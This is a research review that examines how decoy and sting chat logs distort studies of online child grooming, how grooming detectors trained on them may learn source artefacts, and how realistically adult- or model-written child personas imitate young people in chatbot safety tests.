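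Treating threats as the norm would also misrepresent grooming. Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2004), in *Internet-initiated sex crimes against minors*, report that half of the victims were described as being in love with the offender or feeling close to him. Most met him and had sex with him more than once, and offenders used violence in 5% of episodes. These figures don't contradict Chiang and Grant's, because violence in person is different from a threat online. But they describe long attachments, which a two-day sting or a blackmail case reveals little about.

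### Sixty chats, labelled line by line

All of these comparisons either use decoy chats from one team and victim chats from another, or have no victim chats at all. Ringenberg and colleagues compared decoy and victim chats in a single study. They took 20 chats with vigilante decoys from the Perverted Justice corpus, 20 with victims and 20 with police decoys, all from the United States, and labelled every line for the stages of grooming and for 14 tactics.

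The first difference was length.

| | Mean lines per chat | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilante decoys | 1,425 | 1,112 |
| Victims | 523 | 743 |
| Police decoys | 257 | 303 |

The vigilantes' chats were significantly longer than the others. The difference in length between the victims' and police chats could be due to chance, given how widely the lengths vary. The standard deviation for the victims' chats is larger than the mean, so a few very long chats must be raising the average.

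The police chats were short, as predicted for stings, but the vigilantes' chats were nearly three times as long as the children's. The police transcripts were often incomplete. Some started partway through the contact, and others stopped once the officer had enough evidence, so the true average length of the police chats is higher than 257 by an unknown amount.

Ringenberg and colleagues counted the chats in which each tactic appeared at least once. Six tactics differed significantly between the groups. In the table, "willingness" means the offender explored what the other person would agree to, and "reverse power" means he gave the other person control of a decision.

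| Chats containing the tactic, out of 20 | Vigilante decoys | Victims | Police decoys | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age difference | 19 | 7 | 18 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness | 17 | 11 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Sexual history | 19 | 10 | 15 | 0.006 |
| Phone calls | 15 | 11 | 5 | 0.006 |
| Compliments | 20 | 13 | see below | 0.011 |
| Reverse power | 20 | 15 | 14 | 0.03 |

The paper gives the missing entry as 83.3%, which is impossible with 20 chats. It would fit 15 out of 18, so two chats may have been left out of the count, or the figure may be a misprint.

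The other eight tactics showed no significant difference: coercion, sexual violence, discussion of images, bragging, video chat, role-play, negative life stories and negative remarks about one's own body.

Readers can check most of the tests from the counts alone. Take sexual history. It appeared in 44 of the 60 chats, so if the groups did not differ, we would expect it in 14.67 chats of each group and expect 5.33 without it. The actual counts of 19, 10 and 15 miss the expected 14.67 by 4.33, 4.67 and 0.33. The squares of these gaps add up to 40.67. The counts of chats without the tactic miss their expected value by the same amounts, so

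χ² = 40.67/14.67 + 40.67/5.33 = 2.77 + 7.63 = 10.40,

which matches the published value. With three groups, and so two degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(−10.40/2), or about 0.006.

The researchers ran 14 tests, so a p-value of 0.006 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. If the groups did not differ at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Only two tactics, age difference and willingness, remain significant after the correction.

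The Bonferroni correction is strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of any, would keep five of the six results and drop only reverse power. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.7 results below 0.05, far fewer than the six found. The groups surely differ, but it is unclear which tactics they differ on and why.

Willingness was counted in 11 chats with children, compared with 17 for one kind of decoy and 5 for the other. The difference that remains after the correction is mainly between volunteers and police officers. The counts for phone calls follow the same order. Of the 14 tactics, only age difference clearly separates children from both kinds of decoy.

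Even that result may have little to do with how adults play children. Ringenberg and colleagues note that many of the victims apparently already knew the offender, so neither side needed to establish the child's age. Decoys, by contrast, always talk to strangers. Prior acquaintance is a third possible cause of the difference, along with the decoy's aims and the type of offender. It could also explain why sexual history came up less with children.

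### What length alone would do

A chat with 1,425 lines has more chances to contain any given tactic than one with 257. Suppose that a tactic is equally likely to occur on any line, whoever the offender is talking to. If a share v of victim chats contains it, the expected share in chats of length L is

1 − (1 − v)^(L/523).

This gives a rough idea of what the decoy chats would look like if only their length set them apart.

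| Tactic | Vigilantes, expected from length | Vigilantes, observed | Police, expected from length | Police, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 89% | 85% | 32% | 25% |
| Phone calls | 89% | 75% | 32% | 25% |
| Reverse power | 98% | 100% | 49% | 70% |
| Compliments | 94% | 100% | 40% | 83.3% |
| Sexual history | 85% | 95% | 29% | 75% |
| Age difference | 69% | 95% | 19% | 90% |

This calculation is crude because it treats every chat in a group as equally long and ignores how tactics cluster. Even so, chat length accounts for nearly all of the vigilantes' surplus except on age difference. It also accounts for both groups' figures on willingness, one of the two results that remained significant after Bonferroni correction.

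Length cannot explain the difference in the police chats. They were the shortest, and some were fragments, yet sexual history and age difference came up far more often in them than in the children's chats. Evidence-gathering is a good explanation, since an officer has to establish quickly that the man knows he is talking to a minor and what he wants. If this is right, police decoys distort the content of a conversation, while vigilantes mostly make it longer.

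A researcher who wants to know whether offenders say different things to decoys line by line needs to correct for conversation length. But length is also part of how decoys behave. Williams and colleagues, whom Seymour-Smith and Kloess cite, pointed out in 2013 that a decoy will probably stay in a disturbing conversation that a real child might leave. If so, the extra 900 lines in an average vigilante chat may be the most important difference in the study.

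The labelling also deserves some caution. Two people trained on three chats, then both labelled six others and agreed more than 80% of the time. One of them labelled the remaining 51 alone. The researchers chose the 14 tactics because earlier work predicted differences there, so six out of 14 is not an estimate of how much of a grooming conversation a decoy distorts.

Ringenberg and colleagues expected coercion to differ between the groups, as Chiang and Grant's work implies, but found no significant difference. With only 20 chats in each group, the test could easily have missed a real one. If three victim chats had contained coercion and none of the 40 decoy chats had, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would have given a p-value of 0.10 across the three groups. The paper does not give counts for the eight tactics without a significant difference, so readers can't tell whether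 coercion was equally common in all groups or just rare.

### How children resist

The strongest evidence that children behave differently from decoys is qualitative. Ringenberg and colleagues noticed that real victims ended uncomfortable conversations faster than decoys did and refused in firmer language, but they did not count these cases. They dropped an early attempt to label refusals as a separate stage because the two annotators often disagreed about whether a child had implicitly declined. Even experts find a reluctant or evasive reply from a 13-year-old harder to label than a clear refusal.

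The children in Chiang and Grant's transcripts were suspicious from early on. They asked who the man was and why he had contacted them. When he made threats, some denied that he had anything to threaten them with, and some bargained or warned him about the police. Others told him they were frightened, and some gave in. The boys in Seymour-Smith and Kloess's study also objected, negotiated and refused, sometimes believing they were dealing with a girl their own age who owed them fair treatment. The man usually got his way, and he made stronger threats when the boys resisted more.

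Seymour-Smith and Kloess summarise a 2017 study by Kloess, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech, in which most victims seemed curious and took some risks but knew their limits and firmly refused the more extreme requests. Some managed to leave the conversation, but others suffered serious abuse.

If offenders respond to resistance with pressure, and decoys rarely resist, then decoy chats would lack pressure even if the men in them were no different from those who talk to children. This is the best argument for the first of the two causes. Chiang and Grant suggest that undercover officers might try to draw out more forceful behaviour from offenders, so as to act more like a real child. An officer who did so would risk losing the suspect, which an officer seeking an arrest most wants to avoid.

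Victim chats are also a biased sample, because they come from cases that reached the police and researchers usually select the longer ones. Among the 2,500 transcripts from Chiang and Grant's offender, many of those they excluded had fewer than ten lines and mostly recorded failed attempts at contact. A child who ignored the man or blocked him after one message would be among those exclusions. Silence may well be the most common form of resistance, and neither decoys nor the published studies of victims represent it.

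### How offenders respond to decoys

The decoy's behaviour also changes the offender's. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024), in *Are You a Cop?*, studied how offenders come to suspect they are talking to an officer. They read 20 chats with police decoys and 20 with real victims, all from US task forces on internet crimes against children. They sorted the relevant passages into themes, then looked for the same subjects in the victim chats.

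The subjects that made offenders suspicious of officers also came up in conversations with real children, but did not make offenders suspicious there. A subject alone is therefore not enough to reveal an adult, and the surrounding conversation must matter. Checking a persona's messages one at a time may not be enough to make it realistic, because a message may be typical of children and still get a different reaction from the one a child would get.

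A thematic analysis identifies kinds of events without measuring how often they happen, so this study cannot show what share of decoys arouse suspicion. Even a decoy who is believed may not be behaving like a child. The same three researchers wrote the 2021 paper with groups of the same size, and some of the chats may be the same, so the two studies may not be independent evidence. The later study adds that a decoy can distort the offender's side of the conversation as well as the child's. An offender who suspects a trap becomes careful, and his later messages reflect that caution as well as his usual way of approaching children.

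### What decoys get right

The evidence in favour of decoys is thinner but not negligible. Mitchell and colleagues found in 2005 that the characters police played were similar in age and gender to real children in crimes that began online. The study does not support the suspicion that officers invent implausibly young or otherwise atypical victims, at least for the United States in 2000 and 2001.

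Decoy chats also contain most of the same elements as victim chats. Most of the 60 chats that Ringenberg and colleagues labelled included every stage of grooming, regardless of group. Chiang and Grant found that the moves in their victim chats overlapped substantially with those in their earlier decoy chats. Offenders also raised sex early with real children, so early sexual talk in decoy chats need not be a product of eager decoys. The offender in Chiang and Grant's victim chats used 17 identities, 14 of which raised the subject within the first 20 lines of a conversation, and many of the Australian offenders were just as quick.

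Decoys' chat logs show most of what offenders commonly do, though extortion is the most serious omission. The logs are much less reliable for measuring how often offenders do each thing or how long they persist, and least reliable for showing how they respond when a child refuses. Any software trained on these logs will have the same gaps.

The match in age and gender also covers only the part of a persona that an officer can set in advance. An officer can decide before the first message to pose as a 14-year-old girl, and the data suggest that officers choose such details sensibly. But the officer has to improvise how that girl would reply forty messages in, and whether she would still be replying at all, while trying to keep the suspect talking and build a case.

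## What grooming detectors learn from decoy chats

A grooming detector is software that reads a chat and estimates whether an adult is grooming a child in it. Most detectors learn from decoy chats, so they don't learn what those chats leave out. They may also learn differences unrelated to grooming, because researchers have taken the grooming chats from one source and the harmless chats from others.

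### From sting logs to a competition

Perverted Justice published its logs as web pages. Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012) collected 502 of them by hand, about 1.05 million lines in all, for *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*. The volunteers had copied the chats from various services and added their own comments between the lines. Perverted Justice did not release the original files, so Gupta and colleagues could not check whether the logs were complete. The corpus is also ageing. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) reports that Perverted Justice stopped its decoy operations in 2019.

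In 2012, PAN, a lab that runs text-analysis competitions, challenged researchers to find the offenders in a large collection of chats. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) describes the training data as chats involving minors and adults pretending to be minors, but Vogt and colleagues specify that every grooming chat came from a decoy operation. The organisers took the grooming chats from the Perverted Justice corpus and the harmless ones from IRC (an old system of chat channels) and Omegle (a site that paired strangers for conversation). The harmless chats included sexual conversations between consenting adults, so a detector that only looked for sexual words would do badly.

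The organisers cut a chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and dropped pieces with more than 150 messages. *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017), a later study that used the data, gives these sizes:

| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, after cutting | 66,927 | 155,128 |
| Conversations involving an offender | 2,016 | 3,684 |
| Users | over 97,000 | over 218,000 |
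| Offenders | 142 | 254 |

With so few offenders, accuracy is a useless measure. Software that called every test conversation harmless would be right 97.6% of the time.

According to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (Lykousas and Patsakis, 2020), most entrants worked in two stages. A first classifier picked out suspicious conversations, and a second decided which person in each was the offender. In most cases, this meant choosing between two people instead of searching for one user in several hundred.

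Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012), in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, built a variant with three stages and tried it on 60 offenders they had kept out of the training data:

1. A classifier that judged single messages found 56 of the 60, but also accused 93 innocent users.
2. Another classifier, which judged everything a user had written, found 49 and accused 7. A weighted average of the two found 51 and accused 10.
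3. No conversation in the training data contained more than one offender. When the software accused both people in a conversation, the team therefore used the second classifier's scores to decide between them. This left 51 correct accusations and 3 false ones.

Peersman and colleagues suspect that the software sometimes accused both people because the decoys had picked up some of the offenders' vocabulary.

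PAN ranked the entries by a score called F0.5. If precision P is the share of accused users who are offenders, and recall R is the share of offenders found, then

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R),

which gives precision more weight than recall. In the final test, Peersman and colleagues named 170 users, 152 of them correctly, out of 254 offenders. P was therefore 0.894 and R was 0.598, which gives 0.814, the score PAN published. They came sixth of 16 teams. Their recall had been 85% in their own trial, so it fell sharply on new data from the same sources.

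Villatoro-Tello and colleagues won the first task, identifying the offenders, with a score of 0.9346. Entrants did much worse at the second, picking out the lines most distinctive of an offender's behaviour, where the best score was 0.4762. The winners of the first task scored 0.0002 on it, presumably because they submitted hardly any correct lines. The two tasks used different scoring measures, and entrants had no guidelines on which lines would count, so the gap is not a fair measure of the software's ability. Still, the competition produced much better evidence that software could identify offenders than that it could recognise what they were doing.

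### A high score for the wrong reason

Suppose a researcher has 100 grooming chats, all from website A, and 900 harmless chats, all from website B. People on A often greet each other with "hiya", which people on B rarely do.

| | Contains "hiya" | Doesn't contain "hiya" |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats (website A) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless chats (website B) | 9 | 891 |

A detector that flags every chat containing "hiya" finds 95 of the 100 grooming chats and wrongly flags 9 others. Its F0.5 is 0.92, which would have placed it second in the PAN competition. But it has only learned to identify which website a chat came from. On a third website, where "hiya" appears in half of all chats, it would miss half of the grooming chats and wrongly flag half of the others.

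Real detectors combine thousands of weak cues, so the problem is harder to see. Lykousas and Patsakis point out that the PAN organisers didn't remove cues typical of each platform, which could have inflated the scores. They make the same criticism of earlier work by Bogdanova and colleagues, whose software separated decoy chats from two other chat collections with 92% and 94% accuracy. That team had also derived some of its features from the decoy chats it was trying to detect. Lykousas and Patsakis did not measure how much these flaws affected the results.

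Every grooming chat in the PAN data contains a volunteer from the same organisation, and none of the harmless chats does. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the volunteers, even after researchers removed the greetings and other traces of a platform. To prevent this, researchers would need harmless chats involving the same volunteers, such as those with men who never showed sexual interest, but the organisation published only its chats with convicted men.

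Cutting the chats into short pieces is another reason for suspicion. Vogt and colleagues note that many pieces of offenders' chats contain no predatory language, although they count as grooming. If software classifies such a piece correctly, it must be relying on something else, and the source of the chat is a likely candidate. Villatoro-Tello and colleagues removed many of these pieces, along with other unhelpful material, and were left with about a tenth of the data.

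Vogt and colleagues built a more realistic test, in which software had to detect grooming while a chat was still going on. They combined 497 complete decoy chats with harmless pieces from the PAN data. Their detector uses BERT, an early language model, to judge 50 messages at a time, and gives a warning once it has classed about half of the last ten sets as suspicious. The best version found 96% of the grooming pieces with a precision of 82%.

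The detector could have used length as a cue, though. The grooming pieces averaged 64 messages and the harmless ones 36, so a typical grooming piece filled the 50-message window and a typical harmless piece didn't. Vogt and colleagues say their models are not ready for real use.

An experiment in *Luring as a Proxy* (Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach, 2026) gives some idea of how easily software can separate these sources. The researchers trained 12 versions of BERT on material such as advertisements, threats and deceptive game talk, each paired with everyday dialogue. None of the training material was about grooming. They then tested each version on 500 decoy chats and 500 everyday dialogues.

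The version trained on threats classified up to 99% correctly. Fan and colleagues take results like this as evidence that threatening and deceptive language has something in common with grooming. But a version trained on one collection of persuasive dialogues classified only 2% correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so this version had separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped the labels. It must have relied on some large difference between decoy chats and everyday dialogues that had little to do with luring, perhaps how polished the writing was.

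Fan and colleagues acknowledge the swapped labels but leave them for later research. Several other versions scored close to 50%, so not every classifier can tell the sources apart. The 99% also depends on a lenient rule that flagged a chat if the software marked any one of its passages, of which there were up to 25, as suspicious. When the rule required a majority of passages, the same version got 81% right. The threat result may still reflect a real resemblance to grooming, but a test with one source on each side can't establish that.

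Researchers could check for source recognition with little effort by training the same software to tell harmless IRC chats from harmless Omegle chats. If it did this easily, a high score on the full PAN data would be much weaker evidence that it can detect grooming.

### Tests on real victims' chats

The most useful test would be to train a detector on decoy chats and then run it on chats with real victims, but very few researchers have had the data. In 2021, Vogt and colleagues knew of only one detection study that used real grooming chats. That study, by Cheong and colleagues (2015), used messages from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children, and the chats are not public.

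Two studies from 2025 include victims' chats. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) tested three language models on offenders' conversations with victims, police decoys and other decoys. People had scored each four-message passage 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of 12 grooming tactics. The researchers used the total to sort the passages into moderate, significant and severe risk, and the models had to predict the category. All the chats involved grooming, so a model couldn't do well just by telling a source of grooming chats from a source of harmless ones.

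These are the results for one of the models, MPNet, as F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally:

| Risk | Victims | Police decoys | Other decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Significant | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Bihani and Rayz trained and tested a separate model on each group, so the score of 0.68 for victims comes from a model trained on victims' chats. Those chats were not the hardest to classify, but we can't tell from this how well a model trained on decoy chats would have classified them. Bihani and Rayz conclude that the differences between the groups cast doubt on training with decoy chats. That is reasonable, but differences in the amount of text or the mix of tactics could also have affected the scores.

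In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) had a model predict the total tactic score from passages of three messages. The average squared error was between 3.2 and 3.6 for all three groups, but on severe passages it was 9.1 for victims, 7.8 for other decoys and 6.6 for police decoys. A model that gave a score of 0 to a passage containing three full tactics would have a squared error of 9. The model was least reliable on severe passages from chats with real children, even though it had been trained on such chats.

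In the first study, by contrast, MPNet recognised severe passages slightly better in chats with victims than in chats with vigilante-style decoys. In both studies, the models often missed serious grooming when the offender expressed himself indirectly, a weakness that more decoy data would not obviously fix.

Neither study trained a detector on decoy chats and tested it on victims' chats. No other published study appears to have done so either, so the loss in performance is unknown. It could be small, because decoy chats contain most of the tactics that offenders use with children.

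Detectors also need to be tested for false alarms on real conversations. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, examined whether six popular language models too readily flagged a risk of grooming in online conversations between real people. A model trained on text about grooming but not on the PAN data avoids that dataset's source problem, but can still be badly calibrated.

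### Why researchers keep using decoy chats

Researchers have known about these problems for years but still depend on the same data. An and colleagues reviewed work up to December 2025 and listed 16 computational studies that used the Perverted Justice corpus, ten that used PAN 2012, and seven that used ChatCoder2, a labelled collection of Perverted Justice chats. Some studies used more than one of these datasets. Going by the review's references, 25 of the 32 studies on detecting grooming used at least one.

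The main reason is that anyone can download the PAN data from the page *PAN12 Deception Detection* (2012), so a researcher in 2026 can repeat an experiment from 2012 or test a new model on the same chats. Outsiders can't do that with the victims' chats that Bihani and Rayz used. Public access also lets other people find the test's flaws, as Vogt and colleagues did.

The offender's messages in a decoy chat are also real, written by a man who believed he was talking to a child and was later convicted. Few other collections have such reliable labels. Lykousas and Patsakis gathered chat from LiveMe, a live-streaming service, and An and colleagues put the collection at more than 39 million messages from 1.4 million users. Those conversations involved no decoys, but Lykousas and Patsakis had no convictions to confirm which ones were grooming and had to infer it from the content.

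The source problem can inflate the score for the first stage of detection, finding suspicious conversations, but it can't help software with the second, identifying which of two people in the same log is the offender. An early study by Pendar tested only the second stage and achieved an F-score of about 0.93. That is better evidence that software can recognise an offender's language, but Pendar's software only had to distinguish offenders from adult volunteers. Real children might have been easier or harder to distinguish from offenders.

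The men in these chats are real, but they are not necessarily representative. Lykousas and Patsakis argue that men who wanted quick sexual gratification online would soon have moved on, since the volunteers could not go along with everything they asked. The corpus therefore probably contains too few of these men. Street (2025) distinguishes them from men who want to meet a child in person, and expects the two types to use different language.

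How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. If police use it to decide which of thousands of seized chats to read first, an officer will notice most of its false alarms, and even a mediocre detector may save time. Ranking a chat too low is more dangerous, because nobody may read it. If the detector raises alarms automatically on a child's phone, false alarms and missed grooming both matter immediately.

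### Decoy chats in chatbot tests

There is no documented case of testers using decoy chats to write a simulated-minor persona for a chatbot safety test, or grading a chatbot with a detector trained on such chats. Companies rarely publish details of their internal tests, so either may have happened privately.

The closest published example is SERI, an educational chatbot that simulates grooming conversations. An and colleagues report that three people graded its replies in 200 samples by choosing the more appropriate of SERI's reply and the one in the Perverted Justice corpus, which made the decoy chats a standard for judging a chatbot. A good result meant that SERI's replies suited the conversation as well as the logged replies did, not that a real child or offender would have written them.

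Virginia Tech's *Stage Pilot* describes another simulator for prevention training, in which software chooses the next stage of a grooming conversation but can move only between adjacent stages. Grooming is less orderly than that even in decoy chats, where Gupta and colleagues found that offenders raised the idea of meeting throughout the conversation, not just at the end. Language models also evaluated the simulator, so the reported realism of its conversations doesn't rest on a comparison with real ones.

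Decoy chats could also influence chatbot tests indirectly. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark for language models, cites research on how offenders lure children. Much of the wider grooming literature relies on decoys, so a benchmark that draws on it can inherit the gaps in decoy chats even if it contains no decoy messages.

If testers trained a user simulator on the decoys' side of these chats, it would imitate adults imitating children. It would also probably copy the decoys' willingness to keep talking, which could distort a chatbot's measured failure rate in either direction. The rate could be too high, because a persona that never leaves gives the chatbot more chances to fail than many children would, or too low, because testers would never see whether the chatbot pressures a child who refuses.

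Grading with a decoy-trained detector would be riskier still. The precision and recall that Vogt and colleagues report imply that their best detector flagged about 2.6% of harmless pieces of chat. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 260 of 10,000 harmless chatbot conversations, and a careless tester could report a 2.6% failure rate for a chatbot that had done nothing wrong. The false-alarm rate for chatbot conversations could be very different, because the 2.6% comes from IRC and Omegle chats, and chatbots don't write like people in chat rooms.

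Comparing two chatbots with the same detector would not solve this. If the detector has learned to associate chat-room slang with grooming, it will tend to flag a chatbot that writes casually and pass one that makes an equally harmful suggestion in polished prose. Before using a detector to judge chatbots, testers would need to have people label a sample of chatbot conversations, including harmless ones in the same style, and check how often the detector's results match their labels.

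## Whether the personas write like young people

Testers who write a persona's messages themselves, or have a model write them, avoid the gaps in decoy logs, but they still have to guess how a 13-year-old types. They can check whether people believe the persona, or whether its messages resemble those of real 13-year-olds. Most of the evidence concerns the first check, which researchers can do without involving children.

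A persona that uses slang more often than teenagers do is inaccurate, but the slang can make it more convincing. Suppose a slang word appears in 2% of teenagers' messages and 0.2% of adults'. If a reader initially thinks a teenager and an adult are equally likely, seeing the word should make them about 91% sure that the writer is a teenager (0.02 / 0.022). An adult who wants to seem young therefore has a good reason to use the word constantly, even though 98% of teenagers' messages don't contain it.

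### Adults who passed as 13

In *I'm 13. I'm online. U believe me?* (Drouin, Egan and colleagues, 2018), 16 undergraduates aged 19 to 38 posed as a 13-year-old boy or girl in private online chats with 262 adults. The adults came from a US university and from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The students followed a short biographical sketch and an instruction to "chat like a teenager". In some chats they stated an age and gender, in others they also sent a picture, and in others they gave only a school grade. In a control condition, they gave no age or gender.

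When the students stated their age and gender, 83% to 88% of the adults believed the age and 94% to 98% believed the gender. Nearly all the adults (98%) said they relied on several cues, including the stated details, content, writing style and picture.

The adults estimated the student's age at 13 to 14 on average in every condition except the control. Without a stated age or grade, the students' writing was apparently not enough to make them seem 13. Most of the deception may have been stating an age that people had no strong reason to doubt.

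The researchers also found that the students used fewer analytic words and fewer six-letter words than the adults they chatted with, and scored lower on "clout", a measure of how confident or authoritative someone sounds. Students who used more analytic words seemed older. But no real 13-year-olds took part, so the comparison shows only that the students wrote differently from the other adults. They may have written too simply for 13-year-olds, or not simply enough.

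Drouin and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Lincoln and Coyle (2013). *Performing offender identity*, a paper about undercover officers who pose as offenders, cites Lincoln and Coyle for the view that deceiving people about one's identity online is not straightforward. The disagreement is about how easily untrained people can pass as someone else, which probably depends on what they disclose and how suspicious their audience is. Offenders who suspect a police decoy, for instance, are much harder to fool than paid volunteers. Even if Drouin and colleagues are right, an adult may pass as a 13-year-old without writing like one.

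Jacques (2010), in *Software developers tackle online child ‘grooming’*, reports that four out of five children could not tell when they were talking to an adult posing as a child, according to researchers at Lancaster University. The researchers were developing software to estimate a writer's age and gender from language, on the assumption that adults' messages differ from children's in ways that children don't notice.

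Chatbot testers usually state the persona's age or use an account registered to a minor, so they rely less on writing style than an impersonator who gives no age. Style could matter more when a study tests whether a chatbot can estimate a user's age. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers wrote as children on adult accounts, ChatGPT did not move them to its teen version. If OpenAI's software uses writing style to estimate age, poor imitation by adult testers could have contributed to that result, although the testers eventually said they were 13.

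### What trained officers could copy

The forensic linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod, who teach on a UK training programme for undercover officers, have compared impersonations of a child with the child's own messages. In *Linguistic levels of identity assumption in undercover online operations* (2017), trainees impersonated a 14-year-old girl from a closed abuse case. They had two hours to study about 30 pages of her past chats, then talked online with an instructor who played the offender. MacLeod and Grant compared six conversations from before their language training with six from the same trainees three months later.

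| Level of language | What it includes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Spelling and vocabulary | Trainees relied on stereotypes of online writing | Common forms improved, rarer ones often remained wrong |
| Meaning | The mix of statements, questions, requests and promises | Trainees showed little awareness of the girl's pattern | More consistent, but some trainees still struggled |
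| Interaction | Topics raised, taken up and declined | Trainees largely neglected her pattern | Better, with remaining differences mostly due to operational tasks |

Spelling is the easiest level to correct, because an officer can look up a word in the girl's messages and copy it. Even so, training closed only about a quarter of the gap between the trainees' rate and the girl's on one spelling habit, and about a third on the spelling of another common word.

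Topic choice is harder to copy than spelling, because it depends on what the impersonator needs from the conversation. A chatbot tester who spells like a teenager still has to bring up medication to test how the chatbot handles questions about it, whether or not a real teenager would have done so at that point.

There is less evidence on turn-taking. Trainees noted the girl's turn lengths and how she opened and closed conversations, but the published analysis of interaction covers only topics. Pairs of trainees wrote all the later conversations, while single trainees wrote most of the earlier ones, and the study had no untrained comparison group. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice or teamwork. *Language and Online Identities* develops Grant and MacLeod's methods further through case studies of undercover work.

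Unlike most chatbot testers, the trainees had a real girl's messages to copy. A tester given only an age and a backstory for the persona has nothing to compare its writing with and may never notice that the style is wrong.

The way a child brings up a subject can matter more than the child's spelling. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) built five test scenarios from research on how children reveal harm, which they often do indirectly. In one, a child mentions possible abuse while asking for help with homework. In another, the child tells the chatbot about violence and then takes it back. None of the scenarios uses a real child's words.

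Egal and Taskin put the scenarios to six consumer chatbots. All six recognised the harm when a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. None responded as well in the two scenarios where the child hinted at trouble or mentioned it in passing. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so indirectness may not explain the weaker responses. Still, a persona that spells like a teenager but reports abuse as directly as an adult witness could easily make a chatbot look better than it is.

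### Why slang makes a poor disguise

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested how well 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, 24 young people aged 11 to 14 and four AI models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) understood 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, the people born from 2010 to 2024. Claude did best of the four models in every column below, and Llama 3 did worst.

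| Correct answers | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| AI models, worst to best | 58.3% to 68.1% | 42.1% to 56.2% | 32.5% to 42.3% |

The comparison favours the young people, because the models' answers counted as correct if they matched interpretations that Generation Alpha participants had validated. The tasks also differed. The young people saw screenshots and explained expressions in their own words, while the adults filled in questionnaires and the models answered text prompts. The gap is probably real, given its size, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

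Parents knew the basic meaning of about two-thirds of the expressions but recognised how the meaning changed with context for fewer than half. "Let him cook", for example, can be sincere encouragement or mockery. Adult testers are likely to have the same difficulty, so a tester who looks up a phrase's definition can still use it in a way that no 13-year-old would.

Newer models probably know these 100 expressions better than the models in the study did, but slang keeps changing. Part of its purpose is to show who belongs to a group, so a word loses some of its appeal once teachers and advertisers start using it. Parents correctly interpreted only 31% of expressions that were less than three months old. A fixed script can't keep up with these changes, and a user simulator knows only the slang in its training data unless someone supplies newer examples.

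A list of current slang needs regular updating. Researchers in South Korea collected expressions used by young people for *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (2026), then removed those that were obsolete, too niche or hard to interpret without context. Their list would be useless for a persona that writes in another language, and much of it may soon be out of date in Korean.

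Language also varies within one country and one age group. Egal and Taskin note that children who speak Arabic may use a regional dialect, mix in English or write Arabic words in Latin letters. Mehta and Giunchiglia found that AI systems wrongly flagged expressions common among minority youth as policy violations 23% more often than other expressions. A test with one generic teenage voice can't detect such differences, even if some teenagers write exactly that way.

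Messages between friends are an imperfect guide to how young people write to a chatbot, even when the messages are recent and come from the right age group. Mehta and Giunchiglia collected their expressions from games, social media and video sites, where young people mostly write to each other. A 14-year-old who jokes in slang with friends may write to a chatbot in plain sentences, as if using a search engine, or in two-word fragments.

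A persona can easily become a caricature. A tester might combine a word from one region, a spelling habit from one platform and a joke from two years ago. Real teenagers may have used each of these, but perhaps never all together. Plain messages with an occasional informal word are usually safer, because an outdated or misplaced expression is more noticeable than a missing one.

Language models are biased in the slang they invent. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 58,197 slang usages from GPT-4o and Llama-3 with 9,115 from an online dictionary. The models relied much more on newly coined words, whereas people often gave existing words new meanings. Sex and profanity were common themes in the human slang, while the models' slang tended towards positive, vague subjects such as energy and excitement. Wu and Sun suggest that safety training may be one reason.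 They asked for slang in general rather than for a teenager's side of a conversation, but a simulated 15-year-old with the same bias would be a poor choice for testing how a chatbot responds to crude questions about sex.

### Child language written by models

Researchers who study language development have compared models' imitations of children with recordings of real children. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024), GPT-4o and Llama 3 played children aged 2 to 5. The recordings came from CHILDES, which Murali and colleagues also used to check their personas.

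Liu and Fourtassi gave each model a single remark from a real parent and had it answer as the child. The answers were fairly close to real children's in vocabulary, length and complexity, especially GPT-4o's. They then had one copy of a model play the child and another the parent over many turns. The simulated child's utterances became much longer and more complex, and followed the other speaker's meaning too closely. Showing the model three real exchanges first helped only slightly or moderately, depending on the measure.

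A user simulator in a chatbot test is in the second situation, since it exchanges many messages with another model. Rating single messages could therefore miss a drift that develops over the conversation. However, the children in this study are much younger than most personas. A real child might also write longer messages to a chatbot that gives long, polished answers, which can't be tested with recordings of children talking to their parents.

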